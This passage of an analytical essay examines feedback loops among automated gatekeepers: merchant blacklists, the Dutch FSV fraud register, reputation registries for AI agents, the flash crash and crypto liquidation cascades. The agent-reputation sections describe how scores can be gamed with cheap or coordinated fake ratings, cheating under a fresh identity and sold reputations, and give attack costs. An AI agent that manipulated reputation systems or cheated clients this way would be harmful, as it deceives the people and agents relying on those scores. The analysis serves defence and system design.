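MATCH is a single database, but merchants have no single place to appeal an entry. In a privacy notice, Mastercard (2025) makes the banks and other acquirers responsible for the accuracy of their entries and says it will redirect requests to them where appropriate. A merchant must therefore persuade the same firm that closed its account. Acquirers now have to answer a removal request within 30 days, but the rule does not guarantee a review by anyone else. Before the change, according to The Green Sheet, acquirers had no duty to answer. The magazine expects disputes to be resolved faster but gives no figures.

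A central database makes correction easier in one respect, because a single deletion clears the merchant for every later search, an option Soupault's developer didn't have. But an acquirer that has already turned the merchant away may never search again, and the alerts Mastercard describes are for new listings, not withdrawn ones. Mastercard stores every search for a year, so it could use those records to tell those acquirers when an entry was a mistake.

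### Copies that lose their source

The Dutch tax authority also used a central register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), from November 2013 until February 2020. Its staff could copy entries without leaving a record. In *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people and about 30,000 entrepreneurs. Some entries came from police, municipalities or anonymous tips, and many came from rules that automatically selected suspicious tax returns and benefit applications.

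Until early 2018, staff uploaded the selected income tax returns in bulk, with the "fraud" box ticked by default. One employee said about 80% of the returns they handled needed correction, but conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud. When staff added an entry about someone, FSV displayed how many times that person already appeared. According to an internal assessment, this was because one tip meant nothing, but two could justify an investigation. Since the first "tip" might be an automatic selection that nobody had examined, the display encouraged double counting.

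FSV was only partly automated. Staff generally looked people up by hand when assessing a return or an application. But three models for checking VAT returns also used an appearance in the register as a sign of risk, and in 2013 the tax authority used FSV data to set up a risk model for benefits. Verdicts therefore passed from automatic rules into the register, and from the register into automatic models. This could have formed a loop within the tax authority, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not trace any case through the whole loop, and the models that used the register may not have been the ones that supplied it.

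Two of the three main departments that investigated entries usually did not record the result, so a taxpayer they had cleared still appeared as a suspect. Staff could not permanently erase an entry, because the delete function only moved it to a table that users couldn't see. The oldest entries dated from 2000, and the tax authority did not purge any until the day it switched the system off.

By then, copies had spread. Employees could export entries to a spreadsheet, and one told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the system could handle 20,000 to 30,000 at a time before it failed. The tax authority had no rules on exports, did not check them afterwards and kept no log of who had exported what. Staff without permission to use FSV could read the spreadsheets, which would not have changed even if someone had corrected the register. The tax authority had also shared FSV data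 with other public bodies and private parties, according to the regulator's decision to fine the finance minister, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022).

People on the register could face closer checks and financial losses, usually without knowing why. The government admitted that some had suffered disproportionate harm when they needed a payment plan, because the benefits office had labelled them fraudulent too readily. The fine was €3.7 million. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, €750,000 of it was for inaccurate data and €250,000 for keeping data too long. The minister accepted the findings, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), a junior finance minister, told parliament that the tax authority should never have used the system.

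By April 2022, the tax authority had written to about 200,000 people and had told about half of them why they were on the register. It had also opened a contact point for people who thought the register had harmed them, and was preparing a compensation scheme. But it was still trying to find out which organisations had received the data, and neither it nor the people on the register could ask unknown recipients to delete their copies.

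Recalling a wrong verdict depends on records made when the source first shares it. Each copy would need a reference to the original entry, and the source would need a list of recipients. Mastercard already gives every MATCH entry and every search a reference number, which acquirers must keep. If the Dutch tax authority had numbered and logged its exports in the same way, it would have known whom to contact, and a recipient could have checked whether an entry was still valid before acting on it.

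## Reputation scores that AI agents give one another

AI agents have begun to keep records on each other, much as lenders do on their customers. An agent that organises a trade fair for its user might hire a second agent to translate the brochures and buy visitor data from a third, and either could belong to a company the user has never heard of. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a task: do it itself, pass it to a subordinate whose abilities it knows, use an agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. To choose the last option, it needs to know how the unfamiliar agent has performed for others.

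An agent looks up a stranger's shared score before deciding whether to hire it, and adds its own rating afterwards. The score therefore records past verdicts and also influences who gets the next task. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, because a better score and a longer record both bring in more work.

Reputation scores can form a feedback loop when one client's rating leads a second client to hire the same agent, and the second client's rating changes the score that the first client sees next time. If both clients rate work they received, each new rating adds evidence and can correct an error. This correction fails when the raters never bought the agent's work, or when a low score stops anyone from hiring it again.

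### The ERC-8004 registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for keeping AI agents' reputation records on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. It proposes stronger checks for tasks that put more value at risk, with tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026.

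The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and sometimes a link to a longer review, which can include a payment receipt. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, in which a validator repeats the work or verifies a proof of how the agent did it.

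The first two registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and now operate on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The developers withdrew the Validation Registry for rework, so the official deployment lacks the checks intended for the riskiest tasks.

The Reputation Registry has no official score. It can average whichever records a reader selects, and the specification warns against averaging records from all reviewers. Any account may rate an agent except its owner and operators. The 2025 draft required the agent to authorise a client before that client could leave feedback. Dropping this rule stopped agents from choosing their own reviewers, but it also allowed reviews from accounts that had never been clients.

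### What the deployed registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all identity and feedback events on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. Of 173,473 registered agents, few had a valid file listing even one service: 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base. The feedback looked like this:

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
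|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with neither a payment receipt nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A genuine client might not attach a receipt, so the team checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402, a payment system for agents, relies on. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have used free services, so their ratings aren't necessarily false, but a reader can't tell whether they are.

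Scores are also easy to change because most agents have few ratings. If an agent has two ratings that average 85, a single 100 raises the average to 90, and a single very low rating changes it even more. Xiong and colleagues took an average of 90 out of 100 as the level at which a client might trust an agent. Among ratings that appear to use a 100-point scale, one more top rating would lift the median rated agent to that level on all three chains, and five would be enough for 68% to 88% of agents. On Base, submitting a rating typically costs $0.0027, while the median agent whose payments the team could trace had received $0.70. These are calculations from stored ratings, and the team did not try to change any agent's score.

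Even honest records can distort an average, because the registry accepts any kind of number. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those gave an agent's revenue in dollars. Other records used a five-point scale or a yes or no. An agent's average could jump because someone truthfully reported that it had earned $1,600.

The team flagged reviewers as possibly coordinated if their accounts had received their first funds from a common source. Shared funding is weak evidence by itself, because a platform that sets up accounts for its users would produce the same pattern. In the largest groups, however, reviewers also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median Ethereum score by 11 points and lowered the median BNB Chain score by 9.

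Feedback is similarly concentrated in an overlapping dataset. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents, 645 of them from a single address. Liu cautions that such patterns do not establish malice. Many records carry labels such as "liveness", and an automated service that tests whether agents respond could easily produce hundreds of them.

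These studies measured what reviewers wrote, not what clients did after reading it. Xiong and colleagues leave financial harm to later research. An analysis on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, concluded that the standard had "not yet developed into a self-sustaining agent-native trust network". The registries are therefore good evidence that unreliable verdicts appear where other systems can read them, but nobody has traced a feedback loop through the registries. Much of the suspect feedback may also have been invented rather than copied from earlier ratings.

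### When clients refuse low-rated agents

Simulations can follow the whole loop, because the researchers know which agents are reliable. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested Cairn, a system in which agents check a score, use a service and then rate it from 0 to 1. Cairn calculates

score = c·μ + (1 − c)·½

Here μ is the average rating, calculated as if the agent began with one success and one failure, and c is the confidence. The confidence is c = n / (n + k), where n is the amount of evidence and k was 5 in the simulations. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. Ratings lose half their weight every three days.

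Some simulated agents always gave wrong answers. The team compared three ways of assigning tasks and measured how well the scores then identified these "liars". The F1 measure combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect:

| How clients choose an agent | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
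| Only if its score is at least 0.5 and its confidence at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The hard cutoff fails because a refused agent gets no new ratings. Cairn's formula gives a new agent that fails one task a score of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.17. Clients who apply the cutoff then avoid the agent, so the evidence never becomes strong enough to identify it as a liar. As the rating ages, the score rises back towards 0.5 without reaching it and the confidence falls towards zero, so the agent remains shut out. An honest agent that received one mistaken rating would be in the same position. This is the selective labels problem that lenders face. Read strictly, the cutoff also excludes every newcomer, since an unrated agent has a confidence of zero.

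A low F1 means that the community never identified the liars, not that clients kept hiring them, since the cutoff steers work away from them. Under random assignment, the community identified all of them, but only because clients kept accepting wrong answers. Assigning work in proportion to the score seems the better compromise, because low-rated agents get less work but still enough to test them.

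Letting old evidence fade also gives bad agents repeated chances. Some agents answered correctly at first and then turned bad, and the system caught 95% of them during the simulation. They then stopped getting work, so the evidence against them faded. Clients tried them again, and the system caught them again. The same fading would let a repaired agent regain its reputation.

In the simulation, the scores held up against dishonest raters only while those raters were a minority. When nearly half of the agents gave every peer a zero, the system wrongly flagged almost all honest agents. More than half of the reviewers on each ERC-8004 chain were flagged as possibly coordinated, although many of them may be honest and few behave like the simulated agents that gave only zeros. The simulation's honest raters reported exactly what happened to them, but real language models might shift their ratings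 towards a score they had already seen, which would make errors harder to correct.

### How TrustFlow spreads reputation

In Cairn, a rating affects only the agent it describes. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, proposes that reputation should also pass from client to provider, much as Google's PageRank passes importance along links between web pages. Work for a respected client then counts for more than work for an unknown one. In simplified form, the new score of agent j is

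R(j) = 0.85 · Σ w(i→j) · f(R(i)) + 0.15 · T(j) + C(j)

The sum covers every agent i that has dealt with j, and w(i→j) is the share of i's dealings that went to j. The filter f passes on only reputation relevant to the job. T(j) is a starting score based on j's published material, and C(j) is credit from outside signals, such as the standing of j's website. In the full version, each score is a list of numbers, so an agent can have a high reputation in medicine and a low one in law.

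The program repeats this calculation until the scores stop changing. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the factor of 0.85 keeps the loop gain below 1 as long as the filter never enlarges a difference between scores. If two runs start from different scores, the total gap between them therefore shrinks by at least 15% per round, and both runs end with the same result.

Warnings about bad agents make this harder to guarantee. If warnings subtract reputation with a weight β, Seliuchenko's proof requires 0.85 · (1 + β) to be below 1, so β must stay below about 0.18. TrustFlow uses 0.15, and in a test, flagging two malicious agents still cut their reputations by 60% to 66%.

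A calculation can converge on a wrong score. Suppose agents A and B deal only with each other, and an outside source wrongly gives A a credit of 1. If the filter lets everything through and all other inputs are zero, the scores settle at 3.60 for A and 3.06 for B. Restarting the calculation gives the same result, because the scores depend only on the inputs, which still include the wrong credit.

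Withdrawing the false credit returns both scores to zero, so the error doesn't persist as it can when two listings are each kept because of the other. But the proof assumes a fixed record of dealings, and in practice a high score attracts more clients, whose dealings then raise the score further. The published version never discounts old dealings, so those that resulted from an error would still count after someone corrected it.

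Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on an artificial network of 50 agents with ten search queries. Of the top five agents for each query, 78% worked in the field that matched the query. Four simulated attacks lowered this figure by at most 4 percentage points, or two of the 50 top-five places. The test checked only the agents' fields, so it didn't measure whether the scores identified agents that did good work.

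### Proposed fixes and their costs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. If that is too strict at first, the registry could report how many ratings do and do not have such evidence. A receipt proves money changed hands, but not that the work was good, and a strict rule would exclude people who used a free service. Paying someone to judge each job is rarely practical. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluation services can have minimums of $1.00, while a typical agent payment is $0.01.

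Anduin uses payment records instead of ratings. It gives a provider a high score for a particular buyer if customers of the buyer's existing providers also pay that provider. Ramji and colleagues tested the idea on 66 million real x402 payments, with simulated attackers. Their preferred version ranked a buyer's next new provider first for about 23% of 813 buyers, no better than a simple count of shared customers. But an attacker would have to spend an estimated $8,259 to push a false provider to the top of all 813 lists, compared with $358 if the lists were ranked by the simple count.

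A score does well on this test if it predicts what buyers choose, but buyers may choose badly or follow each other. Popularity can be a poor guide to quality. When Chard and colleagues had a language model judge comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, its scores had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity (0.02). Anduin also can't help a buyer with no payment history, and a new provider has no score until somebody tries it.

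Another weakness is that one reviewer can rate the same agent many times. On Base, one had done so 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's influence and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings. These measures would also reduce the influence of a regular client with long experience, and a median could hide a serious fault that only a few clients had encountered. Because accounts cost little to create, the researchers want to apply the cap to groups of accounts with the same source of funds. Unrelated customers whose accounts were funded through the same platform might then have to share a single reviewer's influence.

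In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose giving agents a separate score for each kind of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, as judged by automated tests, and another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, as judged by expert reviewers. Their system would favour the second agent for an audit of software that controls $10 million, while a single overall score would probably favour the first. The proposal has not been built, and it would need shared definitions of each kind of task and check. Each score would also rest on less evidence. Rated agents on the ERC-8004 chains average only two to seven feedback records each, so many would have none for the relevant kind of task.

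None of these fixes stops an owner from selling a good reputation or using it to cheat. Singh notes that ERC-8004 identities can be sold along with their history, and Gatta and colleagues model an agent that cheats once and returns under a new identity. Requiring a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats makes cheating less profitable, but also ties up honest agents' money.

AgentValve, the proposal by Zhang and colleagues, instead limits how much clients can lose. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. Bad feedback on a payment permanently uses up the trust behind it. In tests of a prototype with up to 10,000 simulated false identities, possible losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues'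 data.

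## Markets: prices and credit ratings based on one another

Trading programs read prices much as automated gatekeepers read each other's verdicts, although a price is not strictly a verdict because it does not decide who gets through. The programs then buy or sell in ways that change the next price they read. Because exchanges record every trade, often with the account behind it, researchers can follow a loop in a market step by step, and in one case they have measured its gain.

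### A biology book for $23.7 million

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on how fruit flies develop, on Amazon. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out the rule behind the prices.

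Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a second seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each program read only the other's price, and the loop gain for a full round was

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate the price doubles in just under three days. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $1.35 million after forty, and passes $23 million in the 52nd round. The rule also fits the prices Eisen saw. On the first day bordeebook's copy would have cost about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds bring it to $23.7 million, its peak on 18 April.

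Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a price high enough to cover the purchase. Each strategy makes sense alone, but together they would drive prices up whenever bordeebook's markup exceeded 0.17%, because profnath's discount was too small to offset it.

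The episode ended when somebody noticed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so its rule was still running. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed $1 million again within 38 rounds. A maximum price in either program would have prevented the runaway prices, as would a comparison with the used copies on the same page.

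### The sale that set off the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. In a joint report, the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fall to an automated sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

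The seller was a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program was set to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had once made a similar-sized sale using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

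| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had built up |
| 2:42–2:45:28 | The E-mini loses nearly 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares, at about $40 minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

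The program tracked trading volume, and its own sales added to that volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post by the economist Donald Marron, summarizes the official account as a loop in which the first sales raised volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

This loop is weak by itself. If the program sells 100 contracts and nobody reacts, its target for the next minute rises by nine contracts, a gain of 0.09. The gain reaches 1 only if each contract the program sells leads other traders to exchange about ten more.

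High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, could have supplied some of that extra volume. They were among the first buyers of the program's contracts and then passed many of them on. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of all volume, while reducing their holdings by about 2,000. According to the regulators, who likened this trading to a game of hot potato, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the pause and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

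The program used trading volume to measure demand, so it counted a contract that changed hands ten times as ten contracts' worth of demand. It treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, while the number of lasting buyers was shrinking.

The trading records don't show how strong the loop was. When a program's sales make up 9% of the volume, about ten other contracts are traded for each one it sells, even if none of those trades are a response to it. The loop's gain depends on how many of those trades the program caused, and outside researchers don't have the rules the other programs were following.

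### Ordinary behaviour in an unusual market

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether the high-frequency programs malfunctioned or started behaving differently during the crash. They had confidential records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts that traded most often while keeping their holdings small as high-frequency traders. They then compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, during the crash and on the calm days before it.

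The relationship did not change for high-frequency traders. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on any of the four days, so a sale of 75,000 was far more than they would absorb. The slower intermediaries, whom the researchers call market makers, never held more than 1,500, and their behaviour did change during the crash.

On the calm days, the data appear to show both halves of a loop. High-frequency traders bought when prices had risen over the last few seconds, and after they bought, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for about 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues offer another explanation for the rise after the purchases, that the fastest traders buy from slower ones just before a price change that was coming anyway. They make no causal claim because prices and holdings influence each other, and their data leave out orders that never led to a trade.

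Testing those 16 accounts' programs on an ordinary day would therefore have revealed no fault. The crash began when an unusually large seller entered the market and traders behaved as they usually did.

### The dispute over causes

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, rejected the focus on a single customer. In its reply to the regulators, partly reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME said that the sale made up less than 9% of volume while it lasted, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. More than half of the sale took place while prices were recovering.

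These shares understate the program's role for two reasons. First, the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share fell whenever volume rose quickly. Second, most of the volume came from firms passing contracts back and forth, while the program only sold. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes leading up to the crash, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought.

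The US government later blamed a second seller, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price and move them as the price changed, so that almost none were filled. This practice, called spoofing, gives other traders a false impression of supply. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders on the E-mini's book that day. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders and agreed to pay more than $38 million.

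The admission, made in a settlement, does not establish that the spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the idea with the complete record of orders. They found little or no relationship between orders that far from the market price and later price movements, and consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. The timing supports this conclusion, since Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. But the researchers concede that nobody can rule out that some program was monitoring such orders and withdrew because of them.

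Another explanation involves the links between markets. When E-minis become cheap, some traders normally buy them and sell the matching shares, which spreads the selling over a much larger pool of buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* presents "suggestive evidence" that this trading broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in one market.

These accounts are compatible. A large sale into a nervous market explains why prices fell, and the official report, Aldrich and colleagues, and Menkveld and Yueshen all start from that sale. The feedback through volume helps explain why prices fell so fast. The program was designed to respond to volume, so volume certainly fed back into it, but no published estimate shows how much the loop added to the fall.

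### What five seconds could do

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained on the book, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused trading. It is meant for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. These orders can form their own feedback loop because each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If the waiting orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

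The pause stopped the programs from reacting to one another's trades and gave buyers time to place orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and then began to rise. The sale continued, and buyers took most of the remaining 40,000 contracts as prices rose. This is good evidence that the lack of buyers at that moment was a bigger problem than the total amount for sale.

The pause may not have caused the recovery, though the timing suggests it did. Aldrich and colleagues found that trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been reaching the public price feed with growing delays since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required such trades to be labelled late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they saw made no sense, then returned when they could use the labels to identify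 stale prices. The delay may instead have been only a symptom of heavy trading. The researchers call their observations preliminary and acknowledge that the pause may have been necessary for the feed to recover.

The pause covered only one market and, as with the two blocklists, acting in one place was not enough. Individual shares kept falling afterwards. Four days after the crash, CME Group, which owns the exchange that paused, described how the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several falling shares, including Accenture at 2:46:10. Sell orders went instead to other venues, which had no matching rule, and less than two minutes later Accenture traded at one cent. In total, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

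Some of the one-cent trades were possible because dealers had posted placeholder bids, called stub quotes, at prices they never expected anyone to accept. CME asked for an end to stub quotes and for uniform price limits, trading pauses and rules on cancelling mistaken trades. US exchanges later adopted shared price limits for stocks, which prevent trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes.

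Longer or more frequent pauses have drawbacks. People who need to sell can't do so during a halt, and those who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts. But five seconds may also be too short. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators judged that the pause had worked well on 6 May but might be insufficient if major news were driving prices. A pause would only delay a fall that reflected real information.

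### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Fifteen years later, a news shock did start a crash in crypto markets, which had no trading halt shared across exchanges. On 10 October 2025, an unexpected announcement of 100% tariffs on Chinese imports set off the largest wave of forced sales in those markets up to that point. Within a few hours, exchanges closed positions worth more than $19 billion in about 1.6 million accounts (Garcia Seuma 2026, *Where does the criticality live?*).

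The positions were mostly perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a price while depositing only part of the bet's value. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a price fall of about 10% wipes out a trader's whole deposit. Any further fall would leave the trader owing money that the exchange might never recover. An automated liquidation system therefore sells the position at whatever price it can get once the deposit gets too low. The sale pushes the price down, which may trigger the liquidation of other traders' positions.

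According to the same paper, centralised exchanges usually carry out liquidations in their own markets because they can then make sure no other trader gets in ahead of the sale. So an exchange's system can read a price that its own sales have just lowered. An exchange can reduce this effect by averaging prices from several exchanges, but forced sales on one exchange can then trigger liquidations on another.

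The cascade also spread through collateral, the assets that traders deposit as security. Garcia Seuma dates its start to 20:50 UTC, when one of these assets lost its fixed exchange rate. When such an asset falls in price, the deposit of everyone who uses it loses value, even if their bets have not lost money.

### A measured loop gain

On most exchanges outsiders can't see which trades were forced. Hyperliquid, which runs on a public blockchain, records every forced sale together with the account it came from. A second paper, Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used these records to estimate the loop gain during the crash itself. It is the product of two quantities:

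λ = k · r

Here k is the relative price fall that each dollar of forced selling causes, and r is the further forced selling triggered per unit of relative price fall. If $10 million of forced sales lower the price by 0.1%, and that fall forces another $1.5 million of sales, then λ is 0.15 and forced sales total $10 million / (1 − 0.15), or about $11.8 million.

The estimates of the gain on Hyperliquid stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 throughout 10 October. The loop therefore existed but always faded, adding only 11% to 25% to the selling that started it. A third method, which overestimates the gain in calm markets, showed it falling as the crash reached its peak.

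This is surprising for a crash of that size, because buyers disappear in such crashes and each dollar of selling moves the price further. In the crashes for which Garcia Seuma had Hyperliquid's quotes, the average price impact of a trade rose to between 3.2 and 9.1 times its usual level. But the number of positions still open fell by 45% to 70%, which left fewer accounts to liquidate. The exchange's own backstop also took over 63% of the forced selling instead of sending it to the market, where it would have lowered the price. Garcia Seuma concludes that the severity of a crash depends mainly on the initial shock, the positions in its path and the withdrawal of buyers.

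Contracts on different coins also tended to fall together. In six of the seven crashes in the study, the average correlation between their prices jumped to about 0.85–0.90. Traders in every coin had received the same news and were short of the same cash, which could explain the jump even if programs in one market weren't following those in another.

The measurement covers only one exchange, which leaves a large gap. If a forced sale on Binance lowers a price that Hyperliquid reads, and Hyperliquid's sales then lower a price that Binance reads, the gain of that loop does not appear in Hyperliquid's records alone. As with the earlier group of five gatekeepers, a low gain in one part does not show that the whole is stable. Binance has stopped publishing its detailed liquidation records, so outsiders cannot easily fill the gap.

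### How the forced selling ended

A last-resort procedure called auto-deleveraging helped stop the cascade. When an exchange can't sell a failing position at a price that covers the loss, it closes the position against the positions of traders on the winning side, at a price set by its rules. Nothing is sold on the open market, so the closure doesn't further lower the price that the liquidation systems read. Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, most of it within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

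Traders who had bet correctly bear the cost. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes how Binance ranks them by profit and by how much they have borrowed, and closes the highest-ranked positions first. A trader may have held a winning position on one exchange to balance a losing one on another. If the first exchange closes the winning position, the trader may have to sell the losing one, and the selling then continues in another market.

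Stock exchanges would have paused trading, but crypto markets have no systemwide halt, as Molly White points out in the newsletter *Citation Needed*. The Cosmos token appeared to drop on Binance from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. Binance's website also went down for a time, and customers reported that their automatic stop orders had failed. An exchange that halted trading alone would face a worse version of Accenture's problem, because trading would continue on dozens of other exchanges and it would reopen to customers whose losses had grown during the halt.

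An early warning might have allowed exchanges to raise deposits beforehand. In the first of the two papers, Garcia Seuma looked for warning signs before seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025, testing whether prices, borrowing or order flow became more variable, or slower to recover from small disturbances, in the preceding days. Prices became slower to recover before five of the crashes, but not before the two that began with sudden tariff news, including the one in October 2025. The only sign that appeared before every crash for which data were available was a less variable balance between aggressive buying and selling, as if traders had settled on one side. This sign was too weak to serve as an alarm for any single crash.

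### Language models as traders

Liquidation systems follow fixed rules, whereas a trader that runs on a language model could respond to the market less predictably. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated laboratory experiments on herding among traders, with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information about an asset and followed the market trend less than people had. However, when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to herd in situations where following others was the profitable choice.

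The result differs from the song experiment's, perhaps because each trader had private information clearly relevant to a right answer. The Federal Reserve study is reassuring about imitation, but it offers little evidence about loops like the one on Hyperliquid. A liquidation system sells because the price has crossed a threshold, without imitating anyone, and a language model with a limit on its losses would have to do the same.

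### Do rating agencies follow one another?

At Moody's, S&P and Fitch, committees of analysts set the credit ratings of companies, governments and securities, so the agencies are not automated gatekeepers. However, many automatic rules depend on their ratings, and each agency can see the ratings the others have published.

In *The adjustment of credit ratings in advance of defaults* (2007), André Güttler and Mark Wahrenburg studied borrowers that were rated by both Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, and defaulted between 1997 and 2004. They compared the order and size of the agencies' rating changes before each default. After one agency made a harsh downgrade, the other tended to do the same. The second agency was also significantly more likely to change its rating after a downgrade by the first than after an upgrade.

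Copying would produce this pattern, but every borrower in the sample was on its way to default. Both agencies therefore had good reason to lower their ratings repeatedly, and the one that moved second may only have read the same accounts a few weeks later. The sample also can't show whether a mistaken downgrade spreads, because it excludes companies that survived after an agency wrongly downgraded them.

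Stefano Lugo, Annalisa Croce and Robert Faff studied mortgage securities in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies* (2015) and found signs of herding among all three agencies after the subprime crisis began. By then all three had been badly wrong about the same securities, which gave each a reason not to stand out. But they were also all seeing the same fall in house prices, so shared evidence must account for some of the convergence. Neither study traces a feedback loop between agencies.

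### When a downgrade causes the distress it predicts

A better-documented loop involves the borrower's finances. Some contracts include a rating trigger, a clause that requires a company to hand over cash or securities as collateral if its rating falls below a set level. The clause protects the other party against the added risk, but the company must find the collateral when it is already under strain. This drains its cash, which makes it less able to pay its debts and gives the agencies sound reasons to downgrade it again.

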